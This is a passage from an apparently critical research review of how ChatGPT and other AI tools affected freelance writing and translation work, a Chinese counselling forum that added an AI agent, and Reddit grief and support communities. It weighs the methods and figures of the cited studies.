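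Other figures in the same paper suggest a larger effect. The chance that a writer would start any job in a given month fell by about 10%, and those who found work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 14%, which is much closer to the estimates based on posts.

Even 14% may be too low, because Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023. Their data exclude writers who had lost their clients and closed their accounts. But some of the jobs that disappeared from the records may have continued through private arrangements between clients and freelancers, which the records do not cover.

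Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, found that translators' jobs fell by 9% relative to those of freelancers in construction design, and estimated that translators' earnings fell by 29.7%. The earnings figure is even less reliable as a percentage than the jobs figure, because the estimate involves adding 1 to earnings, which has a different effect in cents than in dollars. The study counted only jobs in each person's main field. Before any adjustment, about a third of the jobs that translators accepted were in other fields, so some translators may have made up part of the loss there.

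| | What they counted | Affected work | Comparison | End of data | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts | Writing and coding | Manual-intensive work | July 2023 | −21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts | 12 replaceable clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | September 2023 | −25% |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts | 917 exposed submarkets | 165 other submarkets | August 2023 | −20% |
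| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Writing and editing | All other occupations | April 2023 | −2% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Translation | Construction design | October 2023 | −9% |

The comparison groups explain some of the remaining differences. Hui and colleagues compared writers with everyone else on Upwork, including programmers and translators, many of whom probably lost work to ChatGPT too. That makes the writers' loss look smaller. Their data also end only five months after the release, when many clients had not yet tried a chatbot.

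### Did a strong record protect freelancers?

Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong track record protected freelancers from losing work. They compared freelancers above and below the median on several measures, including past jobs, past earnings, success rate and hourly rate. Successful writers lost at least as much work as other writers, and successful designers lost clearly more than other designers after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022.

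It seems well supported that strong performers lost work too, but it is less clear that ChatGPT hurt them more than other freelancers. Adding 1 to the number of jobs before taking logs makes the same percentage loss look bigger for busier people. If someone goes from ten jobs a month to eight, the logarithm falls by 0.20. If someone goes from finding one job in 20% of months to one in 16%, the average logarithm falls by only 0.03, although both have lost a fifth of their work.

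### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped web developers but hurt translators. Web developers' jobs rose by 6.4% relative to those of freelancers in construction design, and their earnings rose too.

The researchers explain the contrast with a model of competing freelancers. Let a be the share of a job that AI can do. AI reduces the freelancer's cost of a unit of work from c to (1 − a)c, but it also reduces S(a), the most that any client would pay. If n freelancers compete, each of them does an amount of work

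q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

where b is how quickly the price falls as freelancers offer more work. As AI improves, q rises for as long as each improvement saves the freelancer more than it takes off the price that clients will pay. Beyond that "inflection point", q falls. In this account, ChatGPT had already passed the point for translation but not for web development.

To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues added eleven other fields and a second event, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. As the theoretical model predicts, some fields went from gaining to losing, but none went from losing to gaining. But the two releases were less than four months apart, so a slow reaction to ChatGPT could look like an effect of GPT-4.

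The gain for web developers is also hard to reconcile with the other studies. Demirci and colleagues counted coding among the work that declined, and Liu and colleagues found that posts for programming fell about as much as other exposed work. The comparison group, freelancers in construction design, may explain the difference. Higher interest rates were holding back building in 2023, so these freelancers may have been losing work for reasons unrelated to AI. That would exaggerate the web developers' gain and understate the translators' loss.

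The timing raises the same doubt. The web developers' gain was already at full size in January 2023 and hardly changed afterwards, whereas the translators' loss grew from about 7% in January to 12% in October, which is consistent with gradual adoption. Qiao and colleagues argue that developers could use ChatGPT immediately, which is plausible for some of them. When they used a form of synthetic control as the comparison instead of construction design, the gain shrank to about 4% and the translators' loss to about 5%.

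Even if the gain was real, it may not have lasted. AI can do far more of a web developer's job now than it could in 2023, and under the model, developers would eventually start to lose work as AI improves.

### When clients and freelancers change category

All these estimates compare one kind of work with another on the same platform, so spillover can bias them when people move between the two.

Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs and 100 video jobs a month. They then use ChatGPT for ten of the writing jobs and spend the money they save on ten more video jobs. Writing posts fall by 10%, while the total number of posts stays the same. But a difference-in-differences analysis that compares writing with video reports a fall of 18%, because there are now 90 writing posts for every 110 video posts.

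In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts in the replaceable clusters fell by only 7%. The 25% decline is relative to the unaffected clusters, which must have grown by about 24% (0.93/0.75 = 1.24). The 25% figure is the right measure of displacement if writing and translation would have grown as fast as the unaffected clusters without ChatGPT, but it is too high if ChatGPT caused some of the unaffected clusters' growth.

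Clients who moved are unlikely to explain most of that growth, because there were 45 unaffected clusters and 12 replaceable ones. If all clusters had started at the same size and every lost writing or translation job had reappeared as a post in an unaffected cluster, the true fall would still be about 21%.

Liu and colleagues' estimate is much more vulnerable to lost posts reappearing in the comparison group, because they had only 165 comparison submarkets for 917 exposed ones. If the submarkets were equally large and one in ten lost posts reappeared there, the true fall would be 14% instead of 20%. If all the lost posts did, it would be 4%.

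Liu and colleagues also ran an interrupted time series on the exposed submarkets alone. Because this analysis has no comparison group, clients moving into other submarkets cannot inflate its estimate in the same way. Posts dropped by about 10% at ChatGPT's release and then by roughly another 5% a month relative to their earlier trend. Over the nine months, the fall averaged more than a quarter. If spillover had inflated the 20% estimate, we would expect this fall to be smaller than 20%, but it was larger. However, it also includes any general fall in hiring.

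Freelancers, as well as clients, changed their behaviour after ChatGPT's release. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 people who bid for jobs both before and after it. Those whose earlier bids were mostly for work exposed to ChatGPT shifted towards programming, where jobs paid about 44% more and ChatGPT could help a beginner write code. The share of programming skills in the jobs they bid for rose by 2.3 percentage points relative to freelancers with no exposure. Among freelancers with perfect ratings, it rose by 7 points.

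Clients left faster than freelancers in most types of work, so competition increased. Bids in exposed submarkets fell by 15%, but posts fell by more, so the average post received 15% more bids and a typical bid had about a 13% lower chance of winning. The increase in bids per post was largest in programming, at about 22%.

Freelancers who relied on work exposed to AI and did not switch to other work lost about a fifth of their earnings, while those who switched had no clear loss. This doesn't prove that switching protected their earnings, because people who can learn a new trade in a few months might have kept their clients anyway.

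The move to programming did not distort the main comparison much, because most programming submarkets were probably in the exposed group too. Moves into unexposed work would distort it, in a direction that depends on whether a study tracks freelancers or counts job posts. In a study of freelancers, writers who move take jobs from people in the comparison group, which makes the writers' relative loss look too small. In a study of posts, clients who move into the comparison group make the loss look too large. This may be another reason why counts of posts show larger falls than freelancers' own records.

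### Hiring after the pandemic

ChatGPT was released as a boom in online hiring was ending. Companies had bought a lot of remote work during the pandemic. Interest rates rose quickly from spring 2022, and many companies cut their budgets. A difference-in-differences design removes the effect of a slump that hits all freelance work equally, but a company short of money may stop paying for blog posts and product descriptions before it stops paying for bookkeeping.

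American home sales fell sharply in 2022 and 2023 as mortgage rates rose, so estate agents had fewer properties to describe. This probably explains some of the 52% fall in writing about real estate. The 59% fall for "About Us" pages is harder to explain this way, since companies in every industry have them.

Liu and colleagues tested a placebo date in November 2021 and found no significant effect. This makes a regular year-end dip an unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out the slump, which had not yet begun. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate ChatGPT's effect from changes in the wider economy.

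Teutloff and colleagues' data offer better evidence against a general slump. Total demand for freelancers on the platform rose after ChatGPT's release, according to *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, Complexity Science Hub's press release about the study. A slump could therefore explain the results only if it hit writing and translation while other work grew.

Image generators provide a partial test, because they came out on different dates from ChatGPT and threatened different workers. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for image-related work fell by 17% after the tools came out, and Hui and colleagues found that designers lost jobs and income. But Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image-related submarkets. Hui and colleagues dated the change to April 2022, when few people could use the image generator DALL-E 2 and interest rates had just begun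 to rise, so the designers' losses could be partly due to the slump.

### Company spending up to 2025

If the slump had caused the fall, exposed work should have recovered with the economy. Two studies have data recent enough to check.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an American expense-management company where Stevens works. The records include companies' spending on freelance platforms, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on OpenAI and Anthropic. Freelance platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had paid for freelancers in spring 2022 spent nothing on them in spring 2025.

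Stevens's study is the only one here that shows the same clients spending less on freelancers and more on AI. But many companies hire a freelancer for a single project, so some in the sample would have stopped using freelancers within three years anyway. Stevens chose companies that had used freelancers in each of the first two quarters of 2022 and doesn't report how many such companies usually stop. Some may also have begun hiring the same people directly.

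Stevens also estimates that among the companies that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelance platforms came with only 3 cents more spent on AI. For companies that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, the estimate was 30 cents. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole difference in freelance spending between heavy and light users of freelancers. But unusually heavy spending often falls back anyway, like the unusually popular topics on Stack Overflow, and the heaviest users' spending had been even higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The calculation also leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the time employees spend writing prompts and checking the results.

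### Contracts, skill and price up to 2026

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the work most exposed to AI, such as translation, had 7.0% fewer contracts relative to those in work with no exposure. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%. A temporary slump in 2022 and 2023 would not explain a gap this wide in early 2026.

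The true fall in contracts is probably a good deal larger. Siddiq and Zhang also added 1 before taking logs, and more than half of their quarterly counts are zero. Their sample includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so it leaves out anyone who had given up and closed an account. They assigned exposure from the same profiles, so a translator who had since become a bookkeeper would count as a bookkeeper. As they point out, this misclassification would also make the estimate too small.

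The researchers mainly asked whether clients now give more weight to price and less to skill. If ChatGPT lets a mediocre writer produce a decent text, a client has less reason to pay extra for a good writer. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict a freelancer's number of contracts from self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of the three skill-related inputs fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%.

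These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients hired fewer translators, a translator's profile would predict fewer contracts in the model, and the contribution of the profile would fall, even if clients still chose between translators as before. An hourly rate shows much less about a person's occupation, so its contribution would not fall in the same way.

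Siddiq and Zhang's second test compares freelancers with one another. In the most exposed work, the gap in contracts between people with strong and weak profiles narrowed by an extra 6.2%. The gap between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant, but in the last four quarters it narrowed by a statistically significant 7.9%. People with strong profiles and higher rates had more contracts to begin with, so adding 1 to the contract counts before taking logs could produce some of this narrowing even if everyone lost the same percentage of their contracts.

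Price may therefore matter somewhat more than in 2022, but the study does not show that it now matters more than skill. Siddiq and Zhang could see who won a contract but not who else had bid for it. Liu and colleagues' records include the bids and each freelancer's proposed fee. With newer data of that kind, researchers could check whether clients now pick the cheaper of two bidders more often, even when the other has better ratings.

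## An AI counsellor on a Chinese mental health platform

Counsellors on one large Chinese mental health platform reply to patients for free in public forums and charge for private sessions. In February 2023, the platform added an AI agent to one of the forums, where it answered patients' posts alongside the counsellors.

ChatGPT could draw people away from Stack Overflow because it gave them another place to ask questions. The Chinese agent worked inside the community, so it might also bring people in. Researchers who studied the launch found that counsellors replied slightly more often in the forum that had the agent, but that their replies received fewer likes.

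### Free forums that lead to paid sessions

The platform has over 43 million registered patients and about 42,000 licensed counsellors. It makes most of its money from private sessions, and patients can use the free forums to judge a counsellor before paying. Yan, Kuang and Qiu (2022) found in *Prosocial behaviors and economic performance* that counsellors on a Chinese platform earned more after offering free services, apparently because they had built relationships with patients rather than a better reputation.

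The two forums overlap in purpose. "Thoughts" is more casual, and posts there can be any length. Posts in "Answers" must be longer than 20 words and tend to be more focused questions. The agent replied only in Thoughts. It offered informational and emotional support, and continued the conversation if the patient wrote back. Its replies were about as long as the counsellors', and by the eleventh week they arrived in under 200 minutes.

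The researchers report that the agent wrote nearly 100 times as many replies a week as an average counsellor. They probably mean the average among counsellors who replied at all that week, which works out at five or six replies each. The agent would then have written around 550 replies a week, roughly one per patient post.

### Three comparisons

The researchers randomly sampled 1,663 counsellors who had been active in the forums or in paid sessions. They counted each counsellor's weekly replies in Thoughts from 10 weeks before the launch to 36 weeks after it, and estimated the agent's effect in three ways.

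One difference-in-differences analysis paired 492 counsellors with similar ones on another large Chinese platform that had not added an AI. A second compared all 1,663 counsellors with themselves in the same weeks of 2022. An interrupted time series used only the 2023 data and tested for a jump at the launch. The table gives the estimates in log points.

| Comparison | Replies per week | Length of replies | Likes per reply |
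|---|---|---|---|
| Matched counsellors on another platform | +0.006 | +0.052 | −0.125 |
| Same counsellors a year earlier | +0.025 | +0.113 | −0.102 |
| Interrupted time series | +0.009 | +0.049 | −0.148 |

The rise in replies is least certain in the comparison with the other platform, where it is significant only at the 10% level. None of the changes in reply length is statistically significant, but these estimates are imprecise. In the year-earlier comparison, the 95% interval runs from 9% shorter to 38% longer.

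The margins of error are probably also too narrow. Only one site was treated, as in the four-site study of Stack Overflow, and standard errors clustered by counsellor do not account for an event that affects everyone on that site at once.

### How many extra replies?

The estimate of 0.025 could mean a rise of much more than 2.5%. The average counsellor wrote only 0.077 replies a week in Thoughts, or one every 13 weeks, and 98.6% of the weekly counts are zero. The researchers must therefore have added something to the counts before taking logarithms, presumably 1, as several of the freelance studies did.

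Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if an event changes how many people have a count of zero, a researcher can make such an estimate as large or as small as desired by changing the units. When they repeated published analyses that used a similar transformation, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than its original size in half of the papers.

The same 0.025 rise in the average of log(1 + replies) can come from very different increases in the number of replies. For example, the average would rise by 0.025 if, instead of writing no replies, 36 in every 1,000 counsellors began writing one a week, or if 10 or 11 in every 1,000 began writing ten a week. Given the average of 0.077, the total number of replies would rise by roughly 60% in the first case and almost quadruple in the second.

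The rise is still small in absolute terms, at one extra reply per counsellor every 10 to 28 weeks in these examples. Chen and Roth suggest expressing the change in the average count as a percentage of what the average would otherwise have been. Researchers can often estimate this percentage with Poisson regression.

### A rise that began seven weeks later

In the year-earlier comparison, replies fell in the week of the launch and showed no clear rise until about seven weeks later. The estimates for weeks seven to nine are between 0.036 and 0.041. The researchers think counsellors needed time to adapt. The agent was also getting faster during those weeks, so patients may have taken a while to expect quick replies.

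This delay is hard to reconcile with the interrupted time series, which found a jump at launch. If replies stayed flat for seven weeks and then rose by 0.036, the straight line fitted to the weeks after launch would start about 0.013 too high, and the analysis would show an immediate jump that never happened. A delayed rise could easily have produced the actual estimate of 0.009.

A delay also gives other events more time to affect the result. Seven weeks after the launch was early April 2023, and the comparison weeks in April 2022 came just after Shanghai's lockdown began. Counsellors stuck at home may have replied more often than usual, or less often because they had too many troubles of their own. The comparison with the other platform avoids this problem, and its estimate is a quarter as large.

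Newcomers could also have exaggerated the rise. The data include a count for every counsellor in every week, even though some may have joined partway through. A counsellor who joined in May 2023 would appear to have written no replies in January and then started replying after the launch. Leaving out anyone who joined after the start of 2022 would remove this problem.

### Patients moved from one forum to the other

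Patient posts in Thoughts rose by an estimated 0.734 log points, or 108%, relative to the year before. In Answers, which had no agent, they fell by 1.029 log points, or 64%. The researchers conclude that some patients moved to the forum where they could expect a faster reply.

The move from Answers to Thoughts may account for the whole increase in Thoughts posts. The researchers' regressions imply that without the agent, there would have been about 390 posts a week in Thoughts and 690 in Answers. A 108% rise adds about 420 posts a week to Thoughts, and a 64% fall removes about 440 from Answers. These figures are rough because they average over two years, but they don't suggest that patients asked for help more often across the whole platform.

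It is also unclear whose help those patients wanted. Before February 2023, a post in Thoughts was a request for help from another person, but afterwards some patients may have posted there mainly to talk to the agent. A rise in posts could then be a sign of displacement, whereas a rise on Stack Overflow would suggest the opposite. Counsellors' replies are a better measure of how much human help patients received.

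Some of those replies also moved between forums. In Answers they fell by 0.011 log points, less than half of the estimated gain in Thoughts. But counsellors wrote about four times as many replies in Answers on average, and one of them wrote 292 in one week. If a few such prolific counsellors wrote less, the total would fall substantially while the average logarithm hardly changed. So the total across the two forums may have risen or fallen. Adding up the replies before taking logarithms would show which.

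### More patients or more competition?

The researchers suggest that counsellors replied more in Thoughts because there were more patients to reply to, and because counsellors who wanted paying clients had to work harder to be noticed among the agent's replies.

To separate these explanations, the researchers added the number of patient posts to the year-earlier regression. The estimated effect on replies dropped from 0.025 to 0.002 and was no longer significant. They conclude that counsellors wrote more replies mainly because patients posted more.

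However, the number of patient posts is the same for every counsellor in a given week, so it has only 94 values over the two years. Anything else that made Thoughts busier in spring 2023 would raise both posts and replies, and the extra replies would appear in the regression as an effect of patient posts. Patients may also post more because they see counsellors replying. When the researchers controlled for the counsellors' total replies, the estimated rise in patient posts fell from 108% to 57%.

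Competition could produce the same result. Suppose counsellors who wanted clients replied to a fixed share of posts only because the agent had made them worry about being overlooked. Their replies would rise in step with patient posts, and competition would seem to have no effect of its own. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the two mechanisms.

### Less recognition for each reply

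Counsellors received few likes even before the agent arrived. They averaged about one like for every six replies over the two years, so a fall of 0.10 to 0.15 log points removes much of the little recognition they had. The researchers think the agent's many replies drew patients' attention away from the counsellors' replies.

All three comparisons suggest that likes fell, though only the comparison with the other platform is significant at the 5% level. The researchers describe the fall as immediate and lasting, but the weekly estimates are too erratic to show this. Each estimate compares a week with the one just before the launch, when likes happened to be unusually high. Likes were below that level in eight of the nine earlier periods too.

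If patients were giving their likes to the agent instead, its replies should have gained the likes that counsellors lost. The researchers collected data on the agent's likes but do not report this comparison. Patients might also have liked fewer replies overall, perhaps because those who wanted a quick answer left without reading the other replies.

### Altruistic and commercial counsellors

Lost recognition should matter most to unpaid helpers, so the researchers looked separately at counsellors who had replied in the public forum before the launch but earned nothing from private sessions. They assumed that altruism or recognition motivated this group, whose replies fell by 0.176 log points. Counsellors who had earned money from sessions but never replied in the forum before the launch increased their replies by 0.029 log points.

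The way the researchers formed the groups could have produced both results even if the agent did not discourage altruistic counsellors. The commercial group had written no replies before the launch, so its number of replies could only rise. The altruistic group was made up of people who had recently been replying, and some of them would have stopped anyway.

Suppose 100 counsellors each have a one in ten chance of replying in any given period, and the agent has no effect on them. About ten reply before the launch, and the researchers label those ten altruistic and the other 90 commercial. In the next period, about one of the altruistic counsellors and nine of the commercial ones reply. The altruistic group appears to have mostly stopped replying and the commercial group to have started, although each counsellor's chance of replying is still one in ten.

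Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching people on their earlier outcomes can create the same bias. Comparing the counsellors with themselves in 2022 does not remove the bias if the researchers grouped them by their behaviour in early 2023. As a placebo test, the researchers could group counsellors by what they did just before February 2022 and check whether the two groups also converged that spring, when there was no agent.

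The altruistic group is also small. The number of observations implies 42 counsellors, compared with 607 in the commercial group. Some of the 42 may not have been altruistic, since a new counsellor with no clients has a strong commercial reason to answer questions for free.

The fall in likes makes it plausible that the agent weakened volunteers' motivation. But this study provides little evidence that volunteers left because of it.

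### New clients for private sessions

The researchers also counted how many new clients booked a private session with each counsellor. This number rose by an estimated 0.072 log points for counsellors who replied publicly after the launch and fell by an estimated 0.025 for those who did not. The researchers conclude that counsellors who stayed silent became less visible and lost clients to those who kept replying.

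But the researchers divided the counsellors by what they did after the launch, so cause and effect are hard to tell apart. A counsellor who decided to take on more clients that year would probably have replied more often and accepted more bookings, while one who was leaving the platform would have done neither. The difference between the groups could arise even if public replies brought in no clients.

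Free advice may also help counsellors only up to a point. *Exploring Client Preferences for Psychological Counselors in a Chinese Online Health Community* (2024) followed 487 counsellors on YiDianLing, a Chinese platform of similar size, through 2023. Bookings rose with the number of free answers and then fell. The turning point, calculated from the published coefficients, was around 200 answers, below the average of 276. The study suggests that clients start to suspect that the answers are marketing, though counsellors who are short of clients may also have more time to give free answers.

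For displacement, the total number of new clients matters more than which counsellors they chose. The researchers do not report an overall effect, but their figures imply one. About 222 counsellors replied publicly after the launch and 1,441 did not. The average of the two estimates, weighted by group size, is a fall of 0.012 log points. This is not a percentage either, and it could reflect other differences between 2022 and 2023, or some patients getting enough help from the agent to put off paying for a session.

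### When an AI joins a community

The clearest lesson from the Chinese platform is that people may become more active in the part of a community where an AI answers, even as each of them receives less recognition. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on Stack Overflow, where habitual answerers wrote less after ChatGPT's release but received more recognition for their answers. Fewer people were competing for readers' attention on Stack Overflow, while people in Thoughts also had to compete with a very prolific AI agent.

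People also contributed more on another platform that added AI answers. *Generative AI and Human Knowledge Sharing* reports that people wrote more answers, and longer ones, to questions that already had an AI answer. Experts contributed more too. But the human answers became more similar to the AI's, so some of the extra text may have added little. In a follow-up experiment, the label identifying an answer as AI-generated seemed to matter more than the answer's content.

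An AI does not necessarily reduce the recognition people get if it does a different job from them. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, an AI called CommentRobot comments on users' posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov found that posts with one of its comments received 23% more comments from others and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). The likes went to the posts' writers, and CommentRobot drew attention to them rather than competing with them. These writers did not go on to post more often, which suggests that more recognition does not always lead to more activity.

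An AI can also concentrate on requests that nobody has answered. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes shown widely on the site. Most of their successful notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note. The Chinese platform could similarly have its agent wait a few hours before replying. Patients in distress would wait longer for a first response, but counsellors would have a chance to answer before the agent.

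The effect on the Chinese platform might be different today. In February 2023, few people in China had easy access to a capable chatbot, so a quick AI reply was a good reason to visit Thoughts. Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI* describes patients who now discuss their feelings with DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Doubao, a popular Chinese assistant. One man with depression stopped seeing doctors. A Beijing therapist lost a client who had used an AI to analyse transcripts of their sessions and concluded that the therapist disliked her. These are individual stories, but people who already confide in a chatbot have less reason to visit a forum for an AI's reply, so counsellors there would have fewer chances to meet them.

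## Grief, crisis and relationship communities on Reddit

People who post in r/widowers or r/stopdrinking, a community for people giving up alcohol, usually want something other than facts. If they want recognition from someone who has been through the same thing, ChatGPT has little to offer them, and these communities should be protected from losing posts. But if they want to confide something without being judged, a private chat with ChatGPT may suit them better than a public post, and these communities should lose posts before others do.

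Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the recognition argument to Burtch and colleagues, who thought social ties had protected Reddit's programming communities. They attribute the privacy argument to Gao and Hahn, who took it from a 2024 paper by Wester and colleagues about chatbots that refuse requests.

### Do people want recognition from a person?

The experiment that Ibrahim and Zaki cite for the recognition argument only partly supports it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. The researchers varied both whether a human or an AI wrote the reply and which of the two the label named as its author. The AI label made people feel less heard, as the recognition argument predicts, but people felt more heard by replies that an AI had actually written.

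The two effects roughly cancelled out, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* likewise reports that people in this experiment felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Reddit usually knows which is which, so the comparison with accurate labels is the most relevant. It suggests a chatbot comforts people about as well as an untrained stranger does. The label also mattered less to people who felt positively about AI, so its effect may shrink as more people get used to chatbots.

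People still lean towards humans when they have a choice. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, participants picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". In three studies with a total of 543 people, they chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher.

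This is a modest preference, since about four choices in ten went to the AI even though a human reply was free and immediate. On Reddit, people may wait hours for a reply or never get one. On the other hand, the human replies came from students, online survey participants and crisis responders, and the researchers had not chosen them for having lived through the same situation. A widow may value a reply from another widow much more than one from a sympathetic student, and the experiment cannot measure that difference.

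Some people find machine-written sympathy hurtful. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, researchers asked young people about supportive messages that a care team sends to patients at risk of suicide. Most disliked the idea of an AI writing the messages, even if the team checked them first, and many found it impersonal. But these messages are supposed to show that a particular doctor or nurse is thinking of the patient, which someone who opens ChatGPT doesn't expect.

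### Do people want to confide without being judged?

The most detailed evidence for the privacy argument comes from a survey of 202 American adults in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). All respondents had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts during that year.

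Participants could select several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person. The most common, selected by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, and 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 31% said they could not afford professional help. Most participants were already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire listed more reasons to do with relationships than with access to care, so the results may exaggerate how much relationships matter.

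A 20-year-old man quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* gave a similar reason. He opened up more to ChatGPT about his father's death because he didn't feel he "was being a burden", although he sensed that no real human was behind the messages.

People who fear being a burden have more reason to avoid a friend than to avoid Reddit. A friend who gets a call at midnight may feel obliged to answer, but a stranger on r/GriefSupport can scroll past. Someone who wants to spare their family could therefore choose either a chatbot or a forum. The fear of judgement applies more directly to Reddit, because people can still reply unkindly to a pseudonymous post. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than the 62% figure suggests for the prediction that these communities would lose posts.

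The survey also included only people who had already used AI for support, so it cannot show how many people in distress prefer a chatbot. Chat records suggest that people with more severe depression symptoms use ChatGPT for support more often. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), mental health accounted for 5.7% of ChatGPT use among people who scored at least 10 on a standard depression questionnaire, and 3.1% among those who scored lower. The higher-scoring group sought support in 20% of their conversations about health or mental health, compared with 12.5% for the others. But people with more severe symptoms have more reason to seek help everywhere, so these figures do not show that they posted less on forums.

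### No clear change at ChatGPT's release

Ibrahim and Zaki studied 29 communities they call "human-anchored", where they judge that people want "a witness rather than a fact". These include r/GriefSupport, r/SuicideWatch, r/relationship_advice, r/AlAnon (for the families of alcoholics) and r/MomForAMinute (where strangers offer motherly encouragement). They compared these communities with the same 90 hobby communities, over the same months, as in their study of advice communities.

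Posts in the emotional-support communities fell by 1.8% (0.018 log points) relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8% to a rise of 4.7%. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that the emotional-support communities kept their members, and it would rule out a large early loss.

The placebo dates, when the true effect was zero, show why that reading is unsafe.

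| | Estimate at the real release | Average of 66 placebo dates | Range of placebo estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional-support communities relative to hobby communities | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 |
| Informational communities relative to emotional-support communities | +0.069 | −0.108 | −0.245 to +0.162 |

Before ChatGPT, the emotional-support communities grew by an average of 0.104 log points (11%) a year relative to the hobby communities. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the estimated change of −0.018 should be compared with a rise of 0.104 rather than with zero. The difference is −0.122, a fall of about 11%. The result, which seemed to show that these communities were protected from displacement, would then support the prediction that people took their most private troubles to a chatbot.

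But the growth was too uneven for this correction to be reliable. The placebo estimates have a standard deviation of 0.122, almost four times the regression's standard error for the real release. If we use that spread as a rough margin of error, the corrected estimate could range from a fall of 30% to a rise of 12%.

The result also depends on which earlier years serve as the comparison. The researchers' figures imply average growth of 0.144 for the placebo dates in December 2017, 2019 and 2021, and 0.060 for those in December 2018 and 2020. The estimated fall at ChatGPT's release is 15% after subtracting the higher average and 7.5% after subtracting the lower one.

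The pandemic may explain some of this unevenness. Relative to the hobby communities, posting in the emotional-support communities dropped in 2020 and recovered by late 2021. The pandemic surge in hobbies would have produced this drop even if the number of people asking for comfort had not changed. Part of the growth before ChatGPT could therefore have been a recovery that ended before its release. In that case, there was less growth left to subtract, and the original estimate of −0.018 may be close to the truth. If the growth had more lasting causes, such as people becoming more willing to discuss mental health, it might have continued without ChatGPT.

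Comparing the emotional-support communities directly with the informational ones does not show whether ChatGPT affected them differently. Informational communities gained 0.069 log points relative to emotional-support communities at ChatGPT's release, which might suggest that people turned away from strangers more for emotional support than for information. However, placebo estimates for this comparison span 0.41 log points, and the actual estimate lies well inside their range. Ibrahim and Zaki tried several other ways of calculating it, including one that gave each group its own trend. Those that reduced the bias either relied on risky assumptions about how earlier trends would continue or were too imprecise to detect an effect. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore justifiably decline to say which prediction is right.

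An average across all 29 communities could also hide opposite changes. People may visit r/stopdrinking to hear from others who have stopped drinking, but visit r/confession mainly to get something off their chest. If r/stopdrinking gained posts and r/confession lost them to ChatGPT, both predictions would be partly right and the average might not change. Many questions in r/dating_advice are fairly practical, such as how to reply to a message, and a chatbot can answer those. Grouping the communities by what their members want would help reveal these differences, but the estimate for each group would be less precise.

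### Reddit posts about using AI for support

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, searched 47 mental health communities on Reddit for posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support. They found 5,126 posts made between ChatGPT's release and August 2025, about one in every 700 they examined.

Only a quarter of these posts compared AI with therapy. Of those that did, 639 described AI as worse, 478 as a complement to therapy and 163 as better. The paper concludes that people most often see AI as a complement, but by its own count more posts described AI as worse. The counts are approximate because a language model assigned the labels and often disagreed with the human annotators on this question. The posts also compare AI with therapists, whereas displacement on Reddit depends on how AI compares with other forum members.

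In 1,521 of the posts, people were considering using AI or asking about others' experiences with it, rather than describing their own. AI gave at least some of them a new reason to ask other people for help.

People who post in r/ChatGPT, a community about the chatbot, tend to be more enthusiastic. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, analysed posts and comments from the community's first year. Many users valued ChatGPT because it was always available and did not judge them or get tired of listening, and they often preferred it to human support. Some also used it to prepare for therapy or to write a difficult message to someone they knew, which could lead to more human help.

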